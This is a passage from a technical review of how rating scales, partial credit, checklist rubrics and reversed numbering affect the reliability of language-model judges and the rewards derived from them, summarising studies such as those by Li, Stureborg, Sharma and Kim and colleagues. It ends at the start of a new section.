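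Some disagreements would probably remain on any scale. One MT-Bench item asks how much a startup invests in its third year if it starts with $8,000 and halves the amount each year. On the 0–5 scale, the students gave the chatbot's answers an average of 4.46 and the judges gave 2.60. Li and colleagues found that large gaps like this one typically occur when the score depends on a single detail, in this case one step of arithmetic.

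### How firm the 0–5 result is

Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. A rough calculation, which treats the ICC like an ordinary correlation, gives a range of about 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0–5 scale across all 150 items. This range includes the figures for both other scales. The differences between scales are more certain than this range suggests, because the same people and judges scored the same items each time, but estimating how much more certain would require analyzing the item-level scores. The ranges are very wide for single benchmarks with 25 items, such as 0.15 to 0.76 for the MT-Bench figure of 0.517.

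Li and colleagues reran Llama and Gemini at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, which gives another indication of the noise. Gemini's agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale was 0.766, 0.768, 0.704 and 0.784, respectively. That range of 0.08 is about six times the pooled lead of 0–5 over 0–100. The lead of 0–5 over 0–10 looks more reliable, since it appeared in all eight combinations of model and temperature.

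But all eight comparisons use the same human scores, so any problem with the students' 0–10 ratings would affect all of them. The men's ratings show some sign of a problem. Their reliability (ICC) fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on 0–10, while the women's barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. Agreement between the judges and the men also fell by 0.088, compared with 0.026 for the women. The weak result for 0–10 may therefore be due as much to six human raters as to the language models.

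The experiment also doesn't show how many steps a scale should have, since everyone could use fractions on all three scales. Li and colleagues don't report how often the judges did so. A judge that answered only in whole numbers would have had six possible scores on 0–5 and 101 on 0–100, so differences between its results on the two scales could partly reflect granularity. The prompts may also differ between scales. The published MT-Bench prompt is written for 0–5 and describes five bands, from "Poor" for scores up to 1.0 to "Excellent" for scores from 4.1, but there is no version showing the bands for the wider scales.

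Mixing tasks probably also raises the overall ICC. Harmless text gets a toxicity score near the bottom of the scale and a competent chatbot answer gets a quality score near the top, so a judge can raise its ICC by distinguishing one kind of item from another. On the 0–5 scale, the ICCs for the six individual benchmarks average only 0.72. Even within a benchmark, most comparisons are between answers to different questions. Group-relative advantages depend on differences between answers to the same question, which this experiment wasn't designed to measure.

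On the 0–5 scale, MT-Bench has the smallest average gap between judge and human scores of the six benchmarks, at 8.5% of the range, but also the lowest ICC. This can happen when most answers deserve similar scores. The judges can then score close to humans without being good at telling which answers are better, which a reward has to do.

### How well judges agree with one another

The six judges agree closely on sentence similarity and toxicity, but much less on chatbot answers and summaries. On the 0–5 scale, their ICC as a panel is 0.969 on STS-B and 0.963 on ToxiGen, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval. The students remained consistent on MT-Bench and SummEval, with ICCs of 0.899 and 0.930. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion", because the judges' pooled ICC is 0.944 despite their disagreement on open-ended tasks.

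For a developer who uses one judge, the position is worse. These figures appear to describe the average score of a whole panel, which is steadier than the score of any one member. If the average of $k$ raters has reliability $R_k$, the reliability of a single rater is

$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)R_k}$$

The six-judge panel's reliability of 0.573 on SummEval corresponds to about 0.18 for a single judge, so much of what one judge adds to a summary's score would be specific to that judge. The same conversion gives 0.53 for one of the twelve students.

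The scale makes little difference to how closely the judges agree with one another. Their panel agreement on SummEval is 0.573 with the 0–5 scale, 0.628 with 0–10 and 0.601 with 0–100. On MT-Bench it is 0.632, 0.678 and 0.684. Agreement among the judges is lowest with 0–5 on both benchmarks, even though 0–5 gives the best agreement with human ratings on SummEval.

Disagreement over single items matters less when a researcher needs only an overall conclusion. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as judges, with scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 points, to look for signs that models slant their answers in favour of their developers. On the finer scales, the two judges agreed only moderately on individual scores, but the statistical conclusions were stable across both judges and all four scales. Such disagreement matters more in a policy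 update, because a few individual scores determine the advantages within a single response group.

### The same judge on different scales

Li and colleagues also compared each judge's scores with its own across the three scales, this time on all 5,497 items. They rescaled the scores to 0–1 and computed the ICC. If the scale changed only the units, the ICC would be close to 1. It averaged 0.958 on MoralChoice and 0.949 on ToxiGen, but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.868 and Mistral-7B 0.479.

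Some of that inconsistency may be random variation, since the judges ran at a temperature of 1. Without a second pass on the same scale, it's impossible to say how much the change of scale added.

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well a model's ratings of the same items agreed across five repetitions on one scale and, separately, across two different scales. The judges were older models, GPT-3.5 and four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They rated 1,000 items for each of four criteria (harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness) on four scales: 1–5, 1–10, five verbal grades from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and yes/no.

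Ratings on 1–5 matched those on 1–10 better than they matched the verbal grades, even though the verbal scale also has five steps. The yes/no answers matched the 1–10 ratings poorly on every criterion. For most judges, repeated ratings were also less consistent on the verbal and yes/no scales than on the numerical ones. The exception was Mistral-7B, which was more consistent than GPT-3.5 on most criteria despite ranking below it on MT-Bench. Comparisons between scale types need care because alpha can treat two close numbers as a small disagreement, whereas yes/no answers either match or don't. Lee and colleagues had no human ratings, so a judge could score well on consistency by making the same mistake every time.

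Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, varied range and granularity independently to separate their effects. They paired ranges of several widths with two answer formats, one that allowed any number in the range and one that allowed only whole numbers. Five recent models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale at a time moved a text's score by about a tenth of the range on average and moved about 20% of texts to a different third of the range, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". The main analysis compares the models' scores with one another, not with human labels, so it does not show which scale is right.

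### Ten newer judges on sentiment and toxicity

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten more recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, all written by Grok 4.1 for the study. Ten people rated each sentiment sentence and fifteen rated each toxicity sentence, using whole numbers from 1 to 7. The models used that scale and three others: whole numbers from −3 to 3, decimals from 0 to 1, and whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each model used each scale with three prompts of increasing detail, which made 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt for each task.

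Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to a 1–7 scale and compared it with the human average. In the table below, error is the average distance between a judge's score for a sentence and the human score. Bias is the absolute difference between a judge's overall mean and the human mean, averaged over judges and prompts. Both are in points on the 1–7 scale.

| Judge's scale | Sentiment error | Toxicity error | Sentiment bias | Toxicity bias |
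|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0–1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0–100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The two finer scales have smaller errors on both tasks, but rounding could explain most of their advantage over 1–7. The human reference is an average of ten or fifteen ratings, so it is usually a fraction, such as 4.3, which a judge restricted to whole numbers can't match exactly. If a judge's errors on 0–100 are normally distributed and each score is then rounded to the nearest whole point on 1–7, the expected error rises from 0.33 to about 0.40 for sentiment, and from 0.54 to about 0.59 for toxicity. The observed errors on 1–7 were 0.41 and 0.61. The judges' underlying assessments therefore seem to have been about equally accurate on both scales, with less detail lost to rounding on 0–100.

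Changing only the scale shifted a judge's bias by an average of 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity. The largest shift was 0.93. Most of the toxicity effect came from the −3 to 3 scale, perhaps because judges treated its zero as "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Without that scale, the average shift for toxicity was 0.07. Changing the model shifted the bias by 0.08 points for sentiment and 0.15 for toxicity.

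On toxicity, more detailed instructions reduced the error more than a finer scale did. Going from the shortest prompt to the longest cut the error from 0.68 to 0.50, while going from a 1–7 scale to a 0–100 scale cut it from 0.61 to 0.54. The longest prompt described the points on the scale, set out a procedure and gave more examples, so the improvement can't be credited to those descriptions alone. On sentiment, where the judges were already close to the human scores, the longest prompt cut the error only from 0.39 to 0.36.

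The choice of scale and prompt also changed which judge agreed most with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked the ten models by this agreement under each of the twelve combinations of scale and prompt. Five models came first at least once on sentiment, and six did on toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity rankings and ninth in two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on 0–100.

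These reversals are less important than they sound, because the judges performed so similarly that a tiny change in agreement can move one several places in the ranking. Average agreement on sentiment was about 0.96 by Krippendorff's alpha for all three prompts. Still, a developer who chooses the best judge on a 1–7 scale and then deploys it on 0–100 may not have the best judge for that scale.

Averaging one judge's ratings across several scales corrected little of its bias. Averaging over three scales, excluding the −3 to 3 scale, reduced the bias on toxicity by only 4.6%. Averaging over three models, with the scale and prompt fixed, reduced the bias by 18.6% on toxicity and 27.9% on sentiment, although the 18.6% figure includes the −3 to 3 scale.

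The human raters here used only a 1–7 scale, unlike the students in the experiment by Li and colleagues, who changed scales. The results therefore show which judge scores convert best to a human 1–7 rating, but not whether people and judges would agree more closely if both used 0–100.

### Why GPT-4 did best on 1–10

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) reported an opposing result in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They wanted finer scores because the usual 1–5 scale produced too many ties between summaries. They had GPT-4 grade summaries from SummEval for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The full dataset has 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, with expert ratings from 1 to 5. They changed the scale in GPT-4's prompt but kept the same expert ratings.

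The table gives Kendall's coefficient between GPT-4's ratings and the experts', averaged over the four qualities. GPT-4 gave the single scores at a temperature of 0. The last column uses the average of ten scores sampled at a temperature of 1.

| GPT-4's scale | Possible scores | Single score | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5, whole numbers | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–5, in steps of a third | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
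| 1–10, whole numbers | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100, whole numbers | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Among single scores, the 1–10 scale agreed best with human ratings and the 1–5 scale in whole numbers agreed worst. Allowing thirds on the 1–5 scale recovered most of the difference, which suggests that the main problem with 1–5 is granularity rather than range. Moving to 1–100 reduced agreement on average, although the coefficient for coherence rose slightly, from 0.450 to 0.463, while the one for relevance fell from 0.462 to 0.339. GPT-4 concentrated its scores in a small part of the 1–100 range, so its effective granularity was far below 100.

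The differences between scales largely disappear in the last column, where ten whole-number scores are averaged. On 1–5, averaging allows 41 possible results and raises the coefficient from 0.339 to 0.397, the highest in the column. On 1–10, it lowers the coefficient from 0.428 to 0.389, which Stureborg and colleagues suggest may be due to the higher temperature. It seems that GPT-4 could judge about as well on 1–5 as on the wider scales, but that a single whole number from 1 to 5 was too coarse to express its judgment.

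The conflict with Li and colleagues is clearest on SummEval itself, where they found an ICC of 0.582 on 0–5 and only 0.463 on 0–10. Several differences between the experiments could explain it. Fractional scores on 0–5 avoid most of the ties that weakened the results for whole-number scores on 1–5. The experiments also used different statistics. Scoring every summary too high by the same amount lowers the ICC but not Kendall's coefficient, whereas ties lower Kendall's coefficient but may have almost no effect on the ICC. Li and colleagues report that on SummEval the judges' correlation with people is fairly high but their absolute agreement is much lower. The scale that best matches people's ranking of the summaries could therefore differ from the scale that gives the closest scores.

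Stureborg and colleagues compared one model on one task with experts who rated only on 1–5, while Li and colleagues used 25 summaries and compared the average of six models with students who changed scale along with the models. Neither result refutes the other. The order of scores matters more for a reward than their exact values, so Stureborg and colleagues' warning about whole numbers from 1 to 5 is more relevant, but it comes from a single model that is now several generations old.

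A test on search results comes closer to scoring a group of responses, because documents compete for the same query much as responses compete for the same prompt. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, had GPT-4o score each document's relevance to a search query on scales with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 whole-number points, then sorted the documents by score. They measured the results with NDCG@10, which compares the top ten documents with the best possible order according to relevance labels, where 1 means a perfect order.

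The average result over the ten document collections was 0.527 with two points, 0.558 with three, 0.568 with five, 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven. Most of the gain came from adding a third point, and the average did not rise beyond seven. On one collection, Touché, the result fell from 0.427 with two points to 0.359 with eleven. The average pattern resembles what happens when a normal variable is grouped into grades, where the first few grades also recover most of the information. However, search results may be an easy case because they include documents unrelated to the query. Responses from one policy tend to be closer in quality, so a scale that sorts documents well could still leave many responses tied.

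### Experiments on people

Psychologists were asking how many points a rating scale should have long before language models existed. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, most of them undergraduates, rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service on eleven scales, in random order. There was one scale for each number of points from 2 to 11, and one with 101 points. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

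The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.88, 0.86 and 0.89 for scales with two, three and four points. It rose to 0.91 with five points and 0.94 with eight or nine, then fell to 0.92 with eleven and 0.90 with 101. The differences between the eight- and nine-point scales and the 101-point scale were statistically significant, but most differences between neighbouring scales were not. On the 101-point scale, people wrote down a number instead of circling one, which may have affected its reliability.

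Preston and Colman also checked how well the five ratings predicted a separate overall rating. The correlations ranged from 0.82 with three points to 0.89 with nine or 101, but none of the differences was significant. Coarse scales have a built-in disadvantage on such measures because they leave less variance to correlate. People found the 101-point scale the hardest to use but the best for expressing their feelings, and the two-point scale by far the worst for expressing them. Based on all the evidence, including which scales people liked using, Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points.

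Other researchers have put the useful limit at similar values. In a 1985 simulation, Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer found that agreement between raters improved as scales grew to seven points, but hardly at all from there to 100. In *Strongly agree* (University at Buffalo, 2019), Simms puts the limit at six and doubts that more options would help much. Matell and Jacoby, however, concluded in 1971 that two or three points could be enough, which Preston and Colman's results contradict.

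These experiments don't show any special weakness in the 0–10 scale. In whole numbers, 0–5 has six points and 0–10 has eleven, and Preston and Colman found the same repeat reliability of 0.92 for both. The men's lower reliability on 0–10 in the experiment by Li and colleagues may therefore be specific to that small group. Human limits also don't transfer directly to language-model judges. A long scale may tire people or have more grades than they can keep in mind, while a language model's errors on it may have quite different causes, such as a preference for certain numbers.

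A change of scale can also change the average rating. Dawes (2008), in *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, asked three groups of randomly selected members of the public eight questions by telephone. A group of 300 answered on a five-point scale, 250 on a seven-point scale and 185 on a ten-point scale. After conversion to a ten-point basis, the five- and seven-point scales gave the same mean, and the ten-point scale's mean was 0.3 points lower (p = 0.04). The spread and shape of the answers hardly differed between scales.

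A difference of 0.3 points matters to a company that changes its satisfaction survey and then compares the new score with last year's. It would also matter for a language-model judge with a fixed pass mark, because some responses that were just above the mark would now fail. However, it would cancel out when group-relative advantages are calculated.

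## Agreement on pass/fail and partial-credit verdicts

The experiments so far mostly used a single rating for a whole response. A judge with a checklist instead grades each criterion as pass or fail, sometimes with a third grade for partial credit. Adding the third grade lowers the usual measures of agreement with people, but adding grades can lower those measures even if the judge is just as accurate.

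### Two grades and three

In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied reports from deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long answers with citations. Human experts wrote 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt. Nine expert annotators graded 303 reports from three commercial agents, as did three language-model judges: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They marked each criterion "not satisfied" (0), "partially satisfied" (0.5) or "satisfied" (1).

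The measure of agreement was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each grade equally. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and from 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

However, Sharma and colleagues got the two-grade figures by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", so the higher figure doesn't show that judges do better when asked a pass/fail question.

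Chance explains part of the gap. A judge that guesses at random but gives each grade as often as the humans do gets a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. On a scale where such guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the average results of 0.73 and 0.55 become 0.46 and 0.32.

In the same experiments, two-grade agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56 when a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length. This is barely better than guessing between two grades, so its similarity to the three-grade result for the original criteria is misleading.

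### The same verdicts counted three ways

Macro F1 counts a near miss as a complete miss, which could explain the rest of the gap. The example below shows a human and a judge grading 100 criteria, with numbers invented to match the averages above.

| | Judge: fail | Judge: partial | Judge: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: fail | 15 | 4 | 6 |
| Human: partial | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Human: pass | 6 | 7 | 47 |

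The next table measures agreement on these verdicts with all three grades, and then with the partial grade merged into each of its neighbours.

| Counting | Exact agreement | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three grades | 66% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Partial counts as fail | 74% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Partial counts as pass | 80% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The judge is the same in every row, yet macro F1 rises by 0.18, about as much as in the real data. Kappa also rises, even though it corrects for chance, because like macro F1 it counts a near miss as a full disagreement. Weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as half a disagreement, is 0.46 for the three-grade verdicts, in line with the two merged versions.

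A fair test would have the same judge grade the criteria twice, once with two grades and once with three. Researchers could then reduce the three-grade verdicts to two grades and compare both sets with human verdicts divided at the same point. Sharma and colleagues don't report such a test, so their figures don't show whether offering partial credit makes a judge less accurate.

The agents' scores provide some evidence about discriminative power. The three agents finish in the same order with or without partial credit. Gemini's agent comes first, with 67.7% of the available credit when partial credit counts and 61.5% when it doesn't, and Perplexity's comes last, with 56.6% and 48.7%. The gap between them is slightly wider without partial credit. But these scores are averages over 101 prompts, so they don't show how well either grading method separates responses to a single prompt.

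### When every half mark counts as correct

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also merged three grades into two, and the ranking of the judges changed almost completely. The judges scored plans for using software tools, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of four aspects: the choice of tools, the parameters, the order of the calls, and how much of the user's request the plan covered. A program compared the plan with a known correct sequence and gave each aspect a reference score between 0 and 1. Alignment is 100% minus the average distance between the judge's score and the program's.

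The table shows the results when the judges could see the correct sequence.

| Judge | Share of 0.5 verdicts | Alignment, three grades | Alignment, two grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

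GPT-OSS-20B rises from fifth place to first, and QwQ-32B drops from first to fourth. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.03, so one order is almost useless for predicting the other.

The cause is the merging rule, which turned a judge's 0.5 into a 0 if the program's score was below 0.5 and into a 1 otherwise, so every 0.5 became a correct verdict. A judge that always answered 0.5 would never be wrong. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The two judges that used 0.5 most often gained the most.

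They nevertheless advise developers who need pass/fail verdicts to choose GPT-OSS-20B over QwQ-32B. That doesn't follow from the experiment, because a judge in ordinary use has no reference score for deciding which way to round a half mark. The experiment shows that some judges give half marks more than twice as often as others, and that how those marks are handled can determine which judge looks best. Someone would have to ask the judges pass/fail questions to learn how they would rank on them.

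A neutral rule converts every 0.5 to the same verdict. Verma and colleagues published the joint verdicts of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, so this can be tested on real data. The two judges gave the same grade 87.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. Counting 0.5 as a fail raises agreement to 90.0% and kappa to 0.67. Counting it as a pass raises agreement to 97.2% but lowers kappa to 0.47, because each judge then fails only 2% or 3% of items and they would agree on most items by chance. Merging grades can never lower raw agreement, but it can raise or lower agreement beyond chance.

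These verdicts also suggest that the middle grade is informative. When QwQ-32B gave 0, 0.5 and 1, GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts averaged 0.29, 0.61 and 0.97 respectively. About 95% of the mismatches involved a 0.5, but merging that grade with either neighbour would discard a real difference. The two judges could share some mistakes, so this is evidence that the middle grade is consistent, but not necessarily that it is correct.

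### Where people and judges put the pass mark

When a response partly meets a criterion, graders using a pass/fail scale still have to choose pass or fail. People and model judges often choose differently.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans. Each research goal came with ten criteria that a language model had drawn from a published paper. For 100 machine-learning goals, three experts per goal marked each criterion as met or unmet, and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did the same. The judges agreed with the expert majority 89% to 98% of the time when it marked a criterion as unmet, but only 22% to 49% of the time when it marked one as met.

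For the trained model's plans, the published figures imply that the expert majority passed about 84% of the criteria and Claude passed about 29%. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to partly met criteria. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it at all. The grading rule was also strict, requiring the judges to fail a criterion if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as giving specific detail or avoiding unnecessary cost.

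A judge this strict can still rank the better plan higher, which is what matters for a reward. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, although the rewards came from a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B.

When a judge is stricter than the human raters, agreement statistics count the difference against it, even though the judge's verdict is sometimes the better one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes two ChatGPT answers that two of three human raters placed at the top level for factual accuracy. All five judges called both answers "Partially accurate", and the three language-model judges identified the same false claim in each. One answer said that LED televisions create their images with light-emitting diodes, but in most sets the diodes only light a liquid-crystal panel from behind. The other said that an SD card needs no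 power supply, but it draws power from the device that holds it.

### One rating or a list of checks

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared two ways of grading with a rubric. In one, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score. In the other, it gave a pass/fail verdict on one item per call, and code summed the verdicts.

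One test used 48 biology questions with 1 to 22 criteria each, which three doctoral-level biologists had graded. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | One rating | Summed checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

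The checks helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but only the gain for Claude 3.5 Haiku is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria in one prompt. In a second test, experts had given scores from 0 to 6 to attempts to order DNA through a supplier's software. For all five models, the single rating was closer to the experts' scores than the checks were.

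The study doesn't isolate the effect of the scale, because the second method also changes the number of calls and how much the judge considers in each call. It also measures distance from the experts' scores, not the order of several responses to one question. All five judges are old by current standards, and the benefit for weak models may matter little for newer ones.

### From pass/fail checks to a graded reward

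Adding up pass/fail checks gives a finer reward than a single check does. With $n$ equally weighted criteria, the reward has $n+1$ levels, so seven criteria give eight levels.

Unequal weights allow more reward levels. Weights of 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 allow 14, since the total can be any whole number from 0 to 13. If each weight were double the one before, all 128 combinations of verdicts would give different rewards. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5 and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Errors have negative weights, so a response with enough of them can score below zero.

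The number of levels that occur depends on how the responses differ. The table below compares six cases with seven criteria. Unless noted otherwise, the weights are equal and the verdicts are independent. The tie rate is the share of response pairs with equal rewards.

| Case | Levels allowed | Levels that occur at least 5% of the time | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion met 50% of the time | 8 | 6 | 21% |
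| Same, with weights 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 14 | 8 | 10% |
| Each criterion met 90% of the time | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Five always met, two met 50% of the time | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Response quality varies widely | 8 | 8 | 13% |
| All seven met or missed together, 50% each | 8 | 2 | 50% |

Easy criteria add reward levels that go unused. In the fourth case, the five criteria that every response meets add the same amount to every reward, so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The policy learns the same thing it would from a checklist of the other two. As a policy improves, more criteria become easy, and a long checklist can end up with only a few that still affect training.

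Correlation between criteria can reduce ties. In the fifth case, each response has its own chance of meeting any given criterion, and that chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Good responses then meet most criteria and bad ones miss most, which gives any two criteria a correlation of one third. All eight levels become equally common, and there are fewer ties than with independent criteria. But if all seven criteria always get the same verdict, the checklist has only two levels, like a single pass/fail question.

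The difference also affects how often groups are uniform. With a single verdict that 90% of responses pass, 43% of groups of eight give no signal, as calculated earlier. With seven criteria that each have a 90% pass rate, the figure is 0.3% if the criteria are independent and still 43% if they always agree.

Extra score levels from unequal weights need some caution because they don't come from finer judgment. The judge still gives seven pass/fail verdicts, and the weights determine how combinations of them rank. This is useful if the weights are right, since with equal weights a medical answer that omits a fatal drug interaction can tie with one that omits a polite closing. But a heavy weight also increases the effect of a wrong verdict on that criterion.

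Judges don't seem to be more reliable on criteria with larger weights. *Autorubric* (2026) compared verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 criteria for research reports. Kappa between the two judges was 0.48 for desirable points (weight 1), 0.57 for supporting points (weight 2) and 0.53 for core points (weight 3). A wrong verdict on a core point changes the score three times as much as one on a desirable point. Agreement was also lower for the strongest of the three systems (0.40) than for the weakest (0.65). If the same holds during training, verdicts may become less reliable as the policy improves.

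Partial credit also adds levels to the total score. With half marks, seven equally weighted criteria give 15 possible scores instead of 8, and 26 criteria, about the average in the checklists of Sharma and colleagues, give 53 instead of 27. A long checklist already has many levels, so the extra ones matter most when the checklist is short or only a few criteria still vary. Partial credit can also reveal changes in quality that leave every pass/fail verdict the same, as Cole showed.

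## What changes when only the numbers or labels change

A new scale usually changes several things at once. For example, when Li and colleagues compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, a judge that answered in whole numbers had more grades to choose from on the wider scales. Other experiments keep the responses and criteria fixed and change only the numbers or words that stand for the grades. A judge that treated these labels only as names for levels of quality would give the same verdicts whichever labels were used.

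### Turning the scale upside down

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering, so that on a five-point scale 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6, or from 11 on a ten-point scale. For example, a 2 on the reversed five-point scale counts as a 4.

Some disagreement between the two directions has nothing to do with the reversal, because a judge can give a different score when it simply grades the same response again. This happens even at a temperature of 0, which Kim and colleagues used throughout. They therefore ran the normal prompt twice and calculated a deficit:

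$$D = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

Here $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of items that get the same score in both normal runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that get the same score in the first normal run and, after conversion, in the reversed run. If 90% of items get the same score in both normal runs but only 75% do after reversal, the deficit is 15 percentage points.

Subtracting the share of scores that change on a plain repeat affects which judges look robust. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B changed 19.2% of its scores after the reversal and GPT-5.4 changed 18.1%. But Gemma changed only 2.3% on a plain repeat, while GPT-5.4 changed 13.8%. Gemma's deficit is therefore about four times as large, at 16.9 percentage points compared with 4.3.

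The table gives the deficit for all seven judges, in percentage points. BiGGen-Bench covers many kinds of tasks and describes each grade separately for every item. JudgeBench contains pairs of responses in which exactly one is correct, and RewardBench contains pairs in which one is better or safer. The judges scored each response in a pair separately.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench (1–10) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
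|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The deficit is positive in 34 of the 35 cases and exceeds two points in 30. Some of the smaller figures are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5-mini on BiGGen-Bench reaches 10 points. The MT-Bench figures aren't comparable with the others because exact matches are harder with ten grades than with five. A larger model doesn't necessarily have a smaller deficit. Qwen3.5-122B has a bigger one than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

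The choice of baseline matters only a little. GPT-4o-mini graded a subset of SummEval twice in each direction, repeating 90% of its scores on the normal scale and 87% on the reversed one. Averaging the two baselines lowers its deficit there from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

Reversal affected some criteria more than others. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the numbers when they have to form their own standard. They present this only as a hypothesis because safety, despite its fairly explicit criteria, had one of the larger deficits on BiGGen-Bench.

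Exact agreement between normal and converted scores only partly predicts how reversal would affect a reward. Suppose a judge gives four responses 5, 4, 4 and 3 on the normal scale, and 4, 3, 3 and 2 after reversal and conversion. Every score drops by one, so none match, but the group-relative advantages are identical. If the converted scores were instead 4, 4, 4 and 3, three of the four would match, but the best response would tie with two others. Kim and colleagues compared rankings of whole systems, based on average scores over many items. For most judges on SummEval, rankings from the normal and reversed scales were nearly as similar as rankings from two normal runs. However, averaging can hide changes that would matter in a single response group.

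### Averaging the two directions

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues average the normal score with the reversed score after converting it. Averaging raised agreement with human ratings over a single normal score in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by up to 0.04 in Kendall's coefficient. On the three benchmarks with paired responses, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations.

However, the mixed average uses two judgments instead of one. Averaging two judgments on the same scale would also reduce random error, and it would break some ties because the average can fall on a half point. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the mixed average with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores, for four open models on five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 cases.

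Gemma-4-31B's results on RewardBench show why both comparisons are necessary. The mixed average was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal scores but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed scores, so most of the gain came from using the reversed scale rather than from mixing directions. On SummEval, the mixed average for the same judge was slightly worse than two normal scores.

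Averaging would cancel a directional bias completely only if the two directions produced equal and opposite errors, and reversing the numbers doesn't guarantee that. Averaging does avoid an arbitrary choice of direction, but it requires twice as many judge calls.

### Shifting a five-point scale

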